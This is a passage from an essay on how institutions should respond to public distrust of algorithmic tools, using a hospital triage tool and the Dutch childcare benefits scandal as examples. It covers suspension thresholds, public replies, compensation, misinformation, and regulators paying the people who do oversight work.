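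Suspending a tool requires stronger evidence, because suspending a sound tool harms patients. If that does as much damage as running a harmful tool, the hospital should suspend the tool once harm is more likely than not. A specific complaint (71% probability of harm) would then justify suspension during the investigation, but general distrust (33%) would not. If running a harmful tool does three times as much damage as suspending a sound one, the threshold falls to 25% and general distrust is enough.

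Paaßen and colleagues consider the objection that institutions can't wait for everyone to get over their distrust. They reply that the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI, given the record of discrimination and surveillance. That seems right for a fraud score but doubtful for a tool that finds early cancers, where a few months' delay could lead to deaths.

After the investigation, the institution should answer publicly, because a private reply reaches only the person who complained, and many people with the same worry will have kept it to themselves. Knowles and colleagues want developers to publish what they have already done, what they still need to find out about possible harms, and who has informed their thinking. They also observe that organisations tend to use AI to reduce their own risk of loss while increasing other people's. A hospital could correct this imbalance a little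 by promising in advance to withdraw its triage tool if an outside reviewer finds that it makes clearly more mistakes about one community than another.

If the complaint is correct, the institution must repair the system or withdraw it, and compensate the people it has already harmed. Removing nationality from the Dutch risk model would not have repaid any of the parents. If people object to the practice itself, no repair will satisfy them, and Knowles and colleagues argue that the public needs a real opportunity to reject the system. They mention "People's Councils" as one way to provide it, though a council might reject a useful tool.

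Finally, the institution should measure again, starting with whether the harm has stopped. Knowles and colleagues suggest tracking the attitudes of particular groups over time, though they think the work can succeed even if distrust doesn't fall. Distrust can outlast a repair, so a drop in specific complaints is more informative than a change in distrust, provided that complaining hasn't become harder and a new check of the system shows the same improvement.

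### Misinformation, exploitation and the burden of oversight

False rumours can produce complaints that look specific. The Pakistani parents who feared that polio vaccine would sterilise their children had a specific but false belief. If a false story about the triage tool spread online, complaints might appear in 60% of harmful cases and 30% of harmless ones. A complaint would then raise the estimated chance of harm to only 33%, the same as general distrust would.

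The hospital can guard against this by asking what each person saw. Five patients who each describe a different visit provide much more evidence than fifty who share the same post, since the fifty amount to about one complaint. Sometimes the best response is to say plainly that a claim is false, but the hospital should still ask whether its own conduct made the claim believable, as the CIA's ruse may have done in Pakistan.

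The second objection is that politicians or companies can stir up distrust for their own ends. D'Cruz warns that people who want to turn the public against refugees dwell on dramatic but unrepresentative cases. Something similar happened before the worst of the Dutch affair, when television reported in 2013 that gangs had brought Bulgarians into the country to collect benefits, and politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud. The gangs were real, but the officials who then pursued thousands of innocent parents were also acting on distrust.

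Following Hawley, Matthes thinks distrust is appropriate only towards someone who has made a commitment, which rules out some racist distrust. White citizens can't properly distrust other white citizens for failing to favour their own race, because nobody committed to doing so. The test doesn't rule out distrusting claimants, since they do commit to being honest and a few of them aren't. The mistake in 2013 was to treat a few people's fraud as evidence about everyone who resembled them. To avoid this, an institution should demand evidence about the individual before it acts on its own distrust, but it can demand much less before it looks into someone else's distrust.

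The third objection is the hardest to answer. If institutions rely on distrust to find out about harm, the people they have harmed end up doing the oversight, usually without pay. The Dutch parents had to collect years of documents and learn benefits law while they were in debt to the agency they were complaining about. *Skepticism* (2023), a philosophical essay on distrust under oppression, points out that distrust may be "both necessary and costly to its bearer".

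Paaßen and colleagues accept much of this. Healthy distrust takes time and knowledge that many people lack, and companies keep details of their systems secret. Discrimination by software also tends to affect people one at a time, so each may think their case is isolated unless a campaign group or researcher connects the cases. They conclude that individual distrust is a limited remedy and that institutions and regulators have to do more.

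In the invented figures, 10 of the 20 harmful tools drew no specific complaint. A regulator who waited for complaints would miss them, so it should inspect some systems at random. It should also require the operator to disprove a credible complaint, rather than the complainant to prove it, because the operator has the records. People who give their time should be paid, preferably by the regulator, since a hospital that chose and paid its own critics would probably choose mild ones. A community tired of explaining itself could then stay silent without anyone taking its silence for approval.
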